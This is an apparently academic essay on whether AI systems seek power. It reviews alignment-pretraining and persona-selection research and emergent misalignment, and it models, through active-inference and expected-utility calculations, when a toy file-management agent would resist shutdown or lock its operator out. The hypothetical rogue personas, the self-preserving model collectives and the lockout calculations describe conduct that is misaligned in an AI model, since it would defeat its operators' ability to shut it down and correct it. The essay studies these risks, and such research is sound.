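In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the training-text route directly. They trained four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts and kinds of text about AI. One version was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000. For the other two, they added to the ordinary text millions of artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AIs chose badly in one set of documents and well in the other.

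Each version then answered 4,174 short questions in the role of an AI assistant. A question described a situation and offered two actions. The misaligned action was one that would help with many possible goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The artificial documents covered the situations in about two thirds of the questions, and Tice and colleagues held back the rest to see whether any effect would carry over. The versions chose the misaligned action at these rates:

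| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Held-back situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The text about AI in a model's training data clearly affects what the model predicts an AI will do. But the evidence that stories about dangerous AI create dangerous personas is weaker than the evidence that stories about well-behaved AI prevent them. Adding documents about misaligned AI raised the rate of misaligned choices only from 45 to 51 percent, and only in situations the documents covered. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so these rates may not reflect much of a disposition in either direction. The drop after filtering is better evidence that stories about dangerous AI have this effect, although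 filtering also removed some of the training text about situations of this kind.

Before releasing a pre-trained model, developers post-train it to make its answers more helpful and less harmful. When Tice and colleagues post-trained all four versions, the one trained on extra misaligned documents chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove. In other runs, they added the misaligned documents only near the end of pre-training, and some of the increase in misaligned choices remained after post-training.

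The effect of training on text about well-behaved AIs lasted better. After post-training, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on that text chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary version.

The questions also covered deception and flattery, so these rates don't measure power-seeking alone. The models were too small to carry out a long plan, and each question required only one choice between two written options. Tice and colleagues had the budget for only one full training run per version. For the shutdown choice, their results give some evidence about how much weight the model gives each persona, but very little about what a capable rogue persona would do.

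### Anthropic's persona selection model

Marks and colleagues extend the simulator idea from raw predictors to finished assistants. Anthropic's public summary of the *persona selection model* describes the model's performance as an assistant before post-training as "pure roleplay". The main claim is that this basic picture still holds after post-training, which selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this view, we should predict what the system will do by asking what that character would do.

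The forum version of *the persona selection model* includes a formal statement that resembles the Bayesian calculation above. Pre-training gives the network a probability distribution over personas. Each training example is then evidence about the Assistant, so personas that would have given the rewarded answer become more likely. The result is still a distribution, and the conversation can shift it further, so Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant is the same character in every context.

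This gives a fourth way to raise the risk of power-seeking, by rewarding something that has nothing to do with power. Suppose training rewards a piece of badly insecure code, which the compliant assistant would write 1 percent of the time and the rogue AI 10 percent of the time. If the network treats this as straightforward evidence, the rogue AI's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.53, and the probability of resisting shutdown rises from 0.098 to 0.43. (These numbers are also invented, and one real training example would have a much smaller effect.)

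Some models trained to write insecure code went on to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect disappears when the user explicitly asks for insecure code during training. Marks and colleagues explain that writing bad code on request is evidence of obedience, while inserting it unasked is evidence of malice. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and said there were 38 US states.

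Researchers also looked inside OpenAI's GPT-4o and found a pattern of activity that strongly controls emergent misalignment. The model behaved worse when they amplified the pattern and better when they suppressed it. The same pattern is active when the network processes quotations from morally dubious characters, which makes it more plausible that the training strengthened a type of character the network already represented.

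A critic in the forum discussion thought most of this evidence would have fitted the theory whatever the results. The critic argued that most people who write insecure code are careless rather than evil, so if the models had stayed friendly, supporters would have said that the network had correctly inferred a careless programmer. A co-author of the post replied that the examples in the training data don't look like ordinary carelessness, and that the test is whether training makes malicious behaviour more common. The critic accepted that the bird names were harder to explain away, but still wanted surprising predictions made in advance.

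A serious problem with using the theory to predict power-seeking is that it fits either outcome. If an assistant resists shutdown, we can say that the network selected a defiant persona, and if it accepts, that it selected a compliant one. To predict which will happen, someone has to estimate the weights on the personas from other evidence first. The experiments with filtered texts and requested insecure code are useful because they change something that should shift those weights, then test whether behaviour changes too.

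### Is there an agent behind the persona?

Even if the Assistant persona never sought power, something else in the system might. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this question and leave it open.

At one end of a range of views, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other end, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. An intermediate view includes a simple mechanism, called a router, that learns to choose among personas. If training rewarded the system for keeping users engaged, the router might keep switching personas until it found one the user liked. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its personas cared about it.

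Suppose a router selects which persona responds to the shutdown request, and training rewards only finished file jobs. The router might learn to assign unfinished jobs to a persona that treats the request as part of a document it is copying. The system would then keep running, although that persona has no wish to stay on and may not notice that anyone has asked it to stop. Studying the Assistant's values would not show an operator why. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be crude, so its effective goal should be fairly predictable from its training and may not extend to very different situations.

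They also tested whether preferences appear outside the Assistant's lines. They wrote a user's message telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it would get a pleasant probability puzzle if a coin came up heads, and a request for help poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Over many variants, the pre-trained network that Claude came from usually gave the two results about equal probability.

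So post-training produced more than a neutral predictor playing a well-behaved character. The finding still doesn't require a hidden agent, because the Assistant's preferences may now affect everything the network writes, or the network may have learned to write stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Other evidence counts against the strongest shoggoth view. When researchers give a post-trained model text without the usual chat format, it mostly continues the text much as a raw predictor would, with no sign of a consistent goal.

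A critic of janus's essay gave a different reason to look beyond the personas. A web page might list products of two large primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the page could choose the primes first and multiply them, but a network predicting the page from left to right would have to factor each product. Accurate prediction can therefore require abilities that no character in the text has. This doesn't give the network a goal, but it does mean we can't assume the network's abilities are limited to those of the characters.

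### What training on long tasks may change

janus's argument that the network need not want anything relies on the fact that pre-training ignores the consequences of what the network writes. Reinforcement learning on long tasks doesn't. The system writes commands, sees what they do and tries again, and training strengthens whatever led to success. janus accepted that instrumental convergence becomes relevant once training selects actions by their consequences, and Bereska and Gavves list reinforcement learning as a second source of agency alongside the personas.

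Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without an existing persona. Marks and colleagues mention networks that began with random weights and learned to play chess and Go better than any human without seeing a human game. With a language model, it may be easier for training to adapt an existing character than to build goal-directed behaviour from scratch. They cite mixed evidence from 2025. One group found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in their pre-training data, while another found that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seem to acquire new abilities.

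Developers greatly expanded post-training during 2025, but Marks and colleagues say they didn't notice the persona model becoming a worse guide to behaviour. They present this as an impression, not a measurement. They expect that much larger amounts of post-training would give agency more opportunity to develop outside the persona.

*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) contains a more direct comparison. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model by rewarding answers a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. Models trained this way respond much less to instructions to adopt a persona than models trained to copy good answers, and are worse at playing roles. If this applied to the shutdown choice, a menacing conversation would shift the weights less. That would be an advantage if training had settled on a compliant character, but if it had settled on a defiant one, the operator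 would lose the easiest way to replace it.

However, these experiments don't involve long tasks or tools. They also don't show whether the trained model plays one persona more firmly or relies less on any persona.

One participant in the discussion of *the persona selection model* expected training on long tasks to gradually distort the Assistant, not replace it. They quoted *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which Turner's argument about power as a habit applies to a persona. The model first gathers resources to be more helpful, but reasoning about why it does so takes computing time and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes that reasoning and leaves only the habit of gathering resources. When a co-author of the post asked whether the resulting goals would belong to the Assistant or to the network, the participant said the Assistant, but added that the distinction would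 be breaking down by then.

In the same scenario, single copies of a later model don't mind being shut down, because that happens all the time in their ordinary work. But the collective of copies tries to preserve itself and gain influence. Although the scenario is fictional, it describes a system that would accept shutdown in every test of that choice and still make the generality claim true.

### Does it matter that the agent is only a character?

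*Agentic GPT simulations*, a short forum post whose author calls it highly speculative, grants that the network itself may have no goals but objects that "a simulation of an intelligent agent is no different to the agent itself". A character that realised it was running on a language model might try to prevent the network from ending the scene, and might copy the network onto other computers if it had access to them. The usual argument for power-seeking would then apply to the character in full.

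This seems right about the effects. If a persona sends a command that locks the operator out of the building, the operator is locked out, whatever we think about who sent it. janus made much the same point, that actions are what matter.

But the objection assumes that the persona is a capable planner and that it lasts. Describing a character as a brilliant hacker doesn't give it skills that the network lacks. The network must also keep predicting that the character will plan well, even though many of the schemers in its training data plan badly. And the character lasts only as long as the text supports it. It can write text that makes it more likely to persist, as in the example where one refusal led to another, but a user who changes the subject may end it unintentionally.

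Each of these limits weakens if developers give a persona tools and a lasting memory and train it to finish long jobs. The planning route then comes close to the expected-utility model, and the persona's goal matters more than its origin in a predictor. That origin could still matter to the operator, who can try to replace the persona by changing the text. Whether that works depends on how firmly training has fixed the persona.

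## What does an active-inference agent try to achieve?

In simulator theory, the network makes predictions, and only the personas it simulates may have goals. An active-inference agent both makes predictions and has goals, which it represents as observations it expects to make.

### Preferences as predictions

*Active Inference* (Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, 2022), the standard textbook account of the theory, starts from how organisms stay alive. One of its examples, quoted in a review by Lundh (2026), is a fish. Of all the states the universe could be in, a fish can survive only in the few where it is in water, so it has to act in ways that keep it there.

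The agent has an internal model, called a generative model, of how hidden states of the world change and how they produce observations. For the agent that looks after a company's files, the hidden states might be the condition of the disks, and the observations might be the readings it gets from them. When the model doesn't match the world, the agent can change its beliefs or change the world, as someone does by opening a window when a room is too warm.

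The agent's preferences are also a probability distribution over observations, in which a higher probability means a stronger preference. This is an odd way to represent preferences, because people often want things they don't expect to get. The agent plans as if it believed it would observe what it prefers, which Parr and colleagues call an optimism bias. Lundh doubts that a bacterium has beliefs of this kind. But the mathematics doesn't require the agent to hold false beliefs. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) suggest that the agent keep one model for accurate prediction and a deliberately biased copy to represent its goals.

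### Two ways to write expected free energy

To choose a plan, the agent calculates the expected free energy *G* of each one and favours the lowest. The first way to write it is

*G*(π) = −E[D(Q(*s* | *y*, π) ‖ Q(*s* | π))] − E[ln P̃(*y*)].

The symbols mean the following:

- π is a plan, a sequence of actions.
- *s* is the hidden state that the plan leads to, and *y* is what the agent observes there.
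- Q(*s* | π) is the agent's prediction of the state if it follows the plan, and Q(*s* | *y*, π) is what it would believe after also observing *y*.
- P̃(*y*) is the preference for *y*, written as a probability.
- D(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q × ln(Q/P) measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero only when they are the same.
- E is an average over the observations the agent expects if it follows the plan.

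The first average is the plan's epistemic value, the amount the agent expects its beliefs to change when it sees the result. The second is the pragmatic value, which is higher when the agent expects observations it prefers. Both have a minus sign, so an agent that minimizes *G* tries to make both large.

The second way to write the same quantity is

*G*(π) = D(Q(*y* | π) ‖ P̃(*y*)) + E[H(P(*y* | *s*))].

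Here Q(*y* | π) is the agent's prediction of what it will observe under plan π, and P(*y* | *s*) is the probability of an observation in a given state. H is entropy, −Σ P × ln P, which measures unpredictability, and E now averages over the states the agent expects to reach. The first term, called risk, is the gap between predicted and preferred observations. The second, called ambiguity, is high for plans that lead to states where the agent's senses are unreliable.

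Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, gives a numerical example. An agent is unsure of its position on a line, with a variance of 2. It can stay at 0, where its sensor has a noise variance of 1, or move to 2, where the noise variance is 5. Its next reading would provide ½ ln 3 (about 0.55) nats of information at 0, but only ½ ln(7/5) (about 0.17) at 2. If the agent has no other reason to prefer either place, it stays at 0.

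### The shutdown choice with preferences over outcomes

In the shutdown choice, let O have a preference of *p*, and let A, B and C have (1 − *p*)/3 each. An agent that is off observes nothing, so "observing O" has to refer to the last thing the agent registers before it shuts down, perhaps a message confirming that it is closing down and the files are unchanged. We also assume that the agent can tell the four outcomes apart, so the ambiguity is zero.

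Suppose first that the agent can bring about whichever of A, B and C it chooses. It then knows in advance what it will observe, so no plan has any epistemic value. Accepting has an expected free energy of −ln *p*, and continuing to A has −ln((1 − *p*)/3). The agent accepts when *p* exceeds (1 − *p*)/3, that is, when *p* is above 1/4.

If we permute four different preferences as before, the agent accepts for a quarter of the permutations, like the patient expected-utility agent. The two agents agree because pragmatic value is expected utility, with ln P̃(*y*) as the utility of *y*. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) likewise associates this part of expected free energy with reward in psychology and utility in economics.

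Now suppose the agent can't choose among A, B and C, and considers them equally likely. Perhaps another program decides what happens to the files. The pragmatic value of continuing is still ln((1 − *p*)/3), but the agent will find out which of three equally likely things has happened, which is worth ln 3. So

*G*(continue) = −ln((1 − *p*)/3) − ln 3 = −ln(1 − *p*),

and the agent accepts only when *p* is above 1/2. The lowest number that applies in each row of the table wins:

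| Preference for O | Accept | Continue, outcome known | Continue, outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0.288 |
| 0.4 | 0.916 | 1.609 | 0.511 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 2.303 | 1.204 |

At *p* = 0.25, the agent has no preference among the four outcomes. If it knows what it would get by continuing, it is indifferent between accepting and continuing. If it doesn't know, it continues to find out. Counting goals can't explain this tendency to continue, because permuting four equal preferences changes nothing. Uncertainty alone doesn't explain it either, because an expected-utility agent with the same utilities and odds would still accept whenever *p* was above 1/4. At *p* = 0.7, the preference for O outweighs the value of the information, and the agent accepts whether or not it knows what it would get by continuing.

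This fits *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021), which describes the theory as a combination of Bayesian decision theory and the theory of designing informative experiments. The expected-utility result applies to the decision-theory part, as do the doubts about weighting all permutations equally. The experimental-design part gives the agent a reason to continue that the earlier theorems don't include.

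The added reason is stronger when the agent has more left to learn. If it expects to find A with 90 percent probability, and B and C with 5 percent each, it accepts when *p* is above about 0.33. If the operator tells it in advance which outcome it would find, the threshold returns to 1/4. So an operator could get an agent with *p* = 0.4 to accept by giving it this information, without changing its preferences. More generally, *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents* reports that exploration typically dominates in a new setting until the agent has resolved enough of its uncertainty.

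Oddly, the calculation gives the agent the same ln 3 if a random number generator picks the outcome after the agent decides to continue, even though there would have been no outcome to learn if the agent had not stayed on.

The scale of the preferences also matters to an active-inference agent, although doubling every utility wouldn't change an expected-utility agent's choices. Suppose an active-inference agent prefers O twice as strongly as each of the other outcomes, so that *p* is 2/5. Doubling the utilities, which are logarithms, makes the ratio four to one and raises *p* to 4/7. The agent that doesn't know what it would find then switches from continuing to accepting.

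In many versions, the agent follows a Boltzmann rule, choosing each plan with probability proportional to exp(−*kG*). *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* describes *k* as the agent's confidence in its beliefs about how it will behave. When *k* is 1, the agent in the shutdown choice accepts with probability *p*, whether or not it knows what it would find. The difference returns as *k* rises. With *k* = 4 and *p* = 0.4, it accepts 84 percent of the time if it can choose among known outcomes, but only 16 percent of the time if it can't choose and doesn't know what it will find.

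The standard formula also doesn't represent an agent that looks first and then decides what to do, because it scores fixed sequences of actions, as *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) points out. Being able to inspect the files and then choose among A, B and C would give an agent a further reason to stay on, which the formula leaves out.

### Does curiosity follow from the theory?

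Researchers write expected free energy in several ways that are not always equivalent. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, by Champion, Bowman and colleagues, compares four formulas. The two given above put the preferences on observations and are always equal. The other two put the preferences on hidden states. They are also equal to each other, but their value is at least as high as that of the first two. All four are equal if every state produces its own distinct observation, as we assumed for the shutdown choice.

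Preferences over sensor readings cannot always be translated into preferences over states. In an example from Champion and colleagues, there are two states, and the agent's sensor identifies the right one 60 percent of the time. A modeller gives the two possible readings preferred probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. To match these, the two states would need preferred probabilities of 2 and −1, which are not valid probabilities. With this sensor, no preferences over states could make either reading more than 60 percent likely.

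Champion and colleagues leave open whether an agent would behave differently under the different versions. A small change to the shutdown choice shows that it can. Suppose the agent observes only that it is still on, so A, B and C look the same to it. It knows that continuing would lead to A, and *p* is 0.4. It continues if its preferences are over observations, because "still on" has a preference of 0.6, but it accepts shutdown if they are over states, because A has only 0.2. In this case, the choice of formula settles the earlier problem of whether to group A, B and C together as "carrying on working".

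Whether the agent has preferences over observations or over states also changes what it explores for. If A, B and C look the same and are equally likely, an agent with preferences over observations gets no epistemic value from continuing, because it would never learn which one had happened. An agent with preferences over states still gets the full ln 3. One of the state-based formulas contains a term for the entropy of the states the agent expects to reach. Champion and colleagues say that this term favours a policy that "keeps our options open", but an agent that lands in one of three states by chance can't choose among them, so it doesn't have three options in the sense that mattered for POWER.

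Millidge and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether the drive to explore follows from minimizing free energy. For perception, the agent minimizes a related quantity called *variational* free energy, which is lower when the agent's beliefs explain its observations and higher when they have moved far from its earlier beliefs. The obvious way to extend this to planning, minimizing the same quantity for future observations, would penalize large expected changes of belief. The agent would then seek its preferred observations while exploring as little as possible.

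Expected free energy equals this obvious extension minus the expected information gain. Without the subtraction, the threshold for an uncertain agent in the shutdown choice moves from 1/2 back to 1/4. Millidge and colleagues therefore conclude that the drive to explore exists "by construction". They propose another quantity, the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it wants, which keeps the information term and has a clearer justification. In our example, this divergence gives the same numbers as expected free energy.

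Friston later accepted part of this objection. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) describes variational and expected free energy as fundamentally different kinds of quantity despite their similar form. The objection means that someone who builds an agent to minimize free energy still has to decide whether to include curiosity, though this doesn't make curiosity a bad design.

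Even an agent that minimizes expected free energy may have no reason to explore. Corva reports that Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries proved this for models in which the state changes linearly, all noise has a fixed normal distribution, and actions simply push the state. In these models, an action changes where the agent expects to be but not how uncertain it will be after the next observation, so every plan has the same epistemic value and only preferences affect the choice. The same would be true of Corva's agent if its sensors were equally good at 0 and at 2. The pull towards continuing therefore depends on the agent's situation as well as on the formula.

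### Why not sit in a dark room?

An older and better-known objection is that if organisms act to avoid surprise, an animal should find a dark, quiet room and never leave. Being switched off resembles being in such a room, since nothing happens and the agent has nothing to learn. So if the objection were correct, an active-inference agent would accept every shutdown request and might even ask to be shut down.

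Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) present the dispute as a conversation in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, where Friston replies that surprise is relative to a model. An agent whose model predicts a rich and changing environment will find a dark room very surprising and will leave it. Some animals live in caves, and their models fit caves. In the shutdown choice, the surprise of O is −ln *p*, which is about 4.6 if *p* is 0.01 and about 0.1 if *p* is 0.9, however quiet the off state is.

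This explains why an agent might avoid the dark room, but not why it would go looking for anything new. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* treats these as separate questions. Friston and his colleagues answer the second with epistemic value. In a passage that Lundh quotes, they say that on entering a dark room, "we would turn on the lights," because this would tell us what is in it. Epistemic value explains this behavior in an unfamiliar room, but once the agent has seen that the room is empty, it has little left to learn, and only its preferences can make it leave.

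Thornton, the information theorist in the conversation, complains that Friston's reply fits too many kinds of behaviour. He imagines four robot cameras at a football match, each with its own way of assigning probabilities to what it sees, and each trying to reduce its surprise at a pink blob in the picture. The first crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. The second does nothing, because it expects blobs. The third wanders off and finds a tartan flag, and the fourth recognises a pink elephant and flees. All four minimize surprise, so we can predict very little about an agent's behaviour from knowing that it minimizes surprise.

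Friston accepts that there is a tautology here, since "agents that frequent unsurprising states are in those states frequently". He thinks the theory still has content, because it explains how agents achieve this and because only one model has the lowest free energy in a given environment. The philosopher Clark doubts that there is a single best model, because many different animals share a wood and it isn't clear what would make one of them the best. A later reply to the dark-room objection is that agents leave the room because they are optimistic about finding information and useful things outside. But *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* points out that an agent built for the dark would seek out the room with the same "optimism".

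Thornton's complaint is hard to answer when the question is whether an AI system will accept shutdown, because the answer depends on *p* and the theory doesn't specify *p* for a machine. Evolution comes close to specifying it for animals, since animals that were content in states that killed them left few descendants. An AI system has no such history unless its developers give it one. If a company switches its agent off every night and trains it to expect this, the off state could become as familiar to the agent as a cave is to an animal that lives in one.

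### Strong preferences for familiar states

Friston says in the conversation that organisms keep to "well-trodden paths" among the states they could be in. An agent with strong preferences of this kind would accept or resist shutdown depending on whether being off was familiar. If it had always been running, it would resist because it prefers the observations of a running system, whereas Omohundro's chess player resists as a means to another goal.

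Such an agent may also have less use for extra power than an expected-utility maximizer. Suppose the file agent has a preference of 0.99 for "everything is normal" and 0.01 for "something is unusual", and it can tell which is the case. If it predicts a 0.99 probability that things will be normal, its prediction matches its preferences and its expected free energy is 0. Using extra control to remove the remaining 1 percent chance of something unusual would raise its expected free energy to 0.01. Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips, by contrast, would keep acquiring resources to gain a little more certainty.

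But the same preferences can give the agent a reason to take control when someone threatens its routine. If it learns there is a 20 percent chance that the operator will reorganise the whole system, its expected free energy rises to about 0.43. Locking the operator out would bring the free energy back to 0 if doing so restored the usual 99 percent and did not itself count as unusual. The operator would then lose control of the system, even though the agent was trying to keep things as they were.

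How much control an active-inference agent would need depends on how many things could disturb it. Humans have to keep their body temperature within a narrow range, and they do it partly by sweating. Parr and colleagues add that societies do it by distributing air-conditioning systems, which takes far more control over the surroundings than sweating does.

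## Does a drive to reduce uncertainty amount to seeking power?

An active-inference agent may take control of its surroundings because it strongly prefers them to stay as they are. Some writers claim more broadly that reducing uncertainty is the same thing as seeking power. If that were true, the pursuit claim would follow from the theory itself, and the agent's particular preferences would hardly matter.

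But an agent can reduce its uncertainty in two ways. If it doesn't know what its operator will do with the company's files, it can watch and find out without changing anything, or it can lock the operator out and take control of the files itself.

### Knowing and controlling

Information theory has its own measure of control, called empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines it as the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry about what it later observes:

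empowerment = max I(*A*; *Y*).

Here *A* is the agent's action, *Y* is the later observation, and I is mutual information, the amount that one reveals about the other. The maximum runs over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can produce. An agent that is off has log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and one that can choose among A, B and C has log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Unlike POWER, empowerment is defined without reference to goals.

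Epistemic value is also a kind of mutual information, but between the hidden state of the world and what the agent observes. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) points out that expected free energy reduces to this quantity (with a minus sign) when the agent has no preferences. The resemblance makes it easy to confuse the two. Yet they come apart completely in the two versions of the shutdown choice:

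| After the agent continues | Empowerment | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses among A, B and C | 1.58 bits | 0 |
| Another program chooses at random | 0 | 1.58 bits |

An agent learns nothing from an outcome it chooses, because it already knows what it will see, and it learns the most when it gives up all control and lets another program choose.

An agent's empowerment can rise as its uncertainty falls if it doesn't yet know what its own actions do. Suppose it has three unlabelled buttons and knows only that one leads to A, one to B and one to C. In its own model, every button is equally likely to produce each outcome, so its empowerment is 0. After it reads the manual, its empowerment is 1.58 bits. *Active Inference: A method for Phenotyping Agency in AI systems?* (2026) reports simulations in which a free-energy minimizer's empowerment rose as it explored. But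 the paper calculates empowerment from the agent's own model. Calculated from the buttons' true effects, our agent's empowerment was 1.58 bits from the start. It learned to use control it already had and took none from anyone else. An operator might still worry, because an agent that understands the buttons can do more harm with them.

We can also calculate whether the agent would rather watch its operator or lock them out. Suppose the agent thinks the operator is equally likely to choose A, B or C, and assigns each a preference of 1/3. Watching has an expected free energy of −ln(1/3) − ln 3 = 0. Locking the operator out and running the backup itself has an expected free energy of −ln(1/3) = 1.10, because the agent would know the result in advance and so learn nothing from it. The agent therefore watches, since it chooses the action with the lower expected free energy.

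A strong preference for B reverses this. If the agent's preference is 0.8 for B and 0.1 for each of the others, watching has an expected free energy of 0.51 and locking the operator out has 0.22. The agent switches to the lockout when its preference for B passes about 0.72. An expected-utility agent with the same preferences would switch at 1/3, provided that the lockout had no other drawback, so in this example curiosity raises the preference for B needed before the agent takes control.

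Other questions do require intervention. An agent may have to run an experiment to find out what causes what, and cameras, access permissions and computing time can help it learn more. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) adds that active inference favours observations that are both informative and predictable, which would give the agent a reason to replace an unreliable sensor.

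### Arguments that the two are the same

The simplest argument comes from an introduction to active inference for AI alignment researchers, which equates instrumental convergence with minimizing expected free energy. The theory doesn't fix how far ahead an agent looks, and an AI system might look ahead indefinitely. Its total expected free energy would then be infinite, but it could still make progress by learning to plan further ahead and carry out its plans more reliably. Better planning is close to one of Bostrom's five convergent goals, so this gives the usefulness claim some support, although the introduction contains no proof. It doesn't follow that instrumental convergence and minimizing expected free energy are the same, because an agent with a preference of 0.7 for O minimizes its expected free energy by accepting shutdown, which is the opposite of self-preservation, another of the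 five goals.

Hallgren's *Power-Seeking = Minimising free energy* offers a reason for equating the two, starting with chess programs that score positions at random. These programs play better when they search more deeply, apparently because deeper searches lead to positions with many available moves, and the best of many random scores tends to be higher than the best of a few. The same fact explains why an agent with three options had a POWER of 3/4, and it supports the usefulness claim.

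The next step is the doubtful one. Hallgren divides everything that affects the board into what Alice controls and what her opponent Bob controls, and defines control as the ability to predict. The two shares add up to 1, so Alice gains power whenever she gets better at predicting Bob's moves, and she would have all the power if she could predict them perfectly.

Hallgren asserts this step without deriving it, and it is false if "control" has its ordinary meaning. If Bob has a forced checkmate, Alice could read his mind to learn how she will lose, but she couldn't prevent the loss. Similarly, an agent that knows its operator will cut the power at six o'clock has no control over the shutdown.

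Hallgren also claims that power-seeking doesn't arise in a fully observable Markov decision process, because nothing there is uncertain. But Turner and colleagues proved their theorems in that setting. Their agent knows everything about its environment, and only the observer is uncertain about the agent's goal.

One reader of the post asked for a derivation in a simple case. Another asked whether escaping death would count as minimizing free energy, and the reply was that it would, but only for goals that require action in the future. That excludes an agent that ranks O highest. A third pointed out that an agent needs energy to maintain itself, so a growing agent may exhaust its surroundings, and argued that agents who deal with each other repeatedly often do better by cooperating honestly. Hallgren answered that resources are limited in the long run, and that an AI system might cooperate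 only until it was strong enough to stop. Either could be right, depending on what the agents want and what they can gain from each other, and a drive to reduce uncertainty doesn't determine those things.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, give a more mathematical argument. It concerns AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody could run AIXI, because it would need unlimited computation. Self-AIXI is a related design that predicts its own future actions instead of searching through every possible plan. The argument has four steps:

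1. *Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI.* An earlier paper by Elliot Catt and colleagues proved this under certain conditions, including that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.
2. *Variational empowerment equals empowerment minus an error.* This is a standard identity. Calculating empowerment involves inferring an action from its result, and the error measures how far an approximate inference is from the exact one.
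3. *The error is the gap between the agent's present policy and the best policy.* Hayashi and Takahashi stipulate this by treating the best policy as the exact inference and the present policy as the approximate one.
4. *As the agent learns, it closes the gap, maximizes its empowerment and so tends to seek power.* They argue for the link to power-seeking in words, without a theorem or an experiment.

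Step 3 equates two different probabilities. A policy gives the probability of an action before anyone sees its result, while the exact inference gives the probability afterwards. For example, an agent might press each of the three labelled buttons a third of the time, but once we see outcome B, we know for certain which button it pressed. If the two probabilities were always equal, the mutual information between actions and outcomes would be 0 and there would be no empowerment to maximize.

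Step 4 fails even if we accept step 3. Closing the gap makes the agent's estimate of empowerment accurate in its current state, but doesn't move it to a state with more empowerment. A Self-AIXI agent that gets its highest reward in O would learn to accept shutdown. Its policy would then match the best one, with zero error and zero empowerment.

Hayashi and Takahashi also imagine an agent choosing between two regions with the same short-term reward, one where it has many actions and one where it has few. An agent built to seek empowerment by definition prefers the region with many actions, so the example doesn't show that a curious agent would too.

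### Why expected-utility agents also look first

AIXI does gather information, for a reason known before the concept of empowerment was introduced. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the proof in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

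The agent can either choose an action *a* now or make a free observation first. If *e* stands for the possible results of the observation, then

max Σ P(*e*) × EU(*a* | *e*) ≤ Σ P(*e*) × max EU(*a* | *e*),

where both maximums are over the available actions. On the left, the agent has to choose one action to suit every result. On the right, it can choose the best action for each result. The two sides are equal if one action is best whatever the agent observes.

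Suppose the file agent can check a disk before it answers a shutdown request. The disk is equally likely to be sound or damaged. The agent values O at 0.6, and continuing is worth 1 if the disk is sound and 0 if it is damaged. Without the check, it accepts and gets 0.6. With the check, it continues only if the disk is sound and averages 0.8, so the check is worth 0.2. If the agent valued O at 1.5, it would accept in either case and the check would be worth nothing.

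An active-inference agent would add ln 2 for learning about the disk, whether or not the result could change its answer. So both agents check a disk that might matter, but the expected-utility agent does it to make a better choice and the active-inference agent partly just to know. They act differently when getting the information has a downside, or when it comes too late to use, as it did for the agent that continued just to see what would happen to the files.

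Good assumed that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and that making the observation doesn't affect how well its actions turn out. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to evidence that leaves the agent uncertain about what it saw. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" because the assumptions can fail. For example, the second assumption can fail when an AI agent reads its operator's private messages, if the operator finds out and changes plans as a result.

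### What a knowledge-seeking agent wants

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, compared four ideal agents modelled on AIXI:

- The *reward-seeker* tries to get a high reward signal.
- The *goal-seeker* tries to make observations that satisfy a given goal.
- The *prediction-seeker* tries to predict its next input correctly.
- The *knowledge-seeker* tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible.

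Each agent has a "delusion box" that lets it alter its inputs before they reach it. The reward-seeker uses the box to give itself the highest reward. The goal-seeker fakes the observations it wants, and the prediction-seeker feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict. The knowledge-seeker doesn't keep using the box, because it can't learn anything about the outside world from invented inputs.

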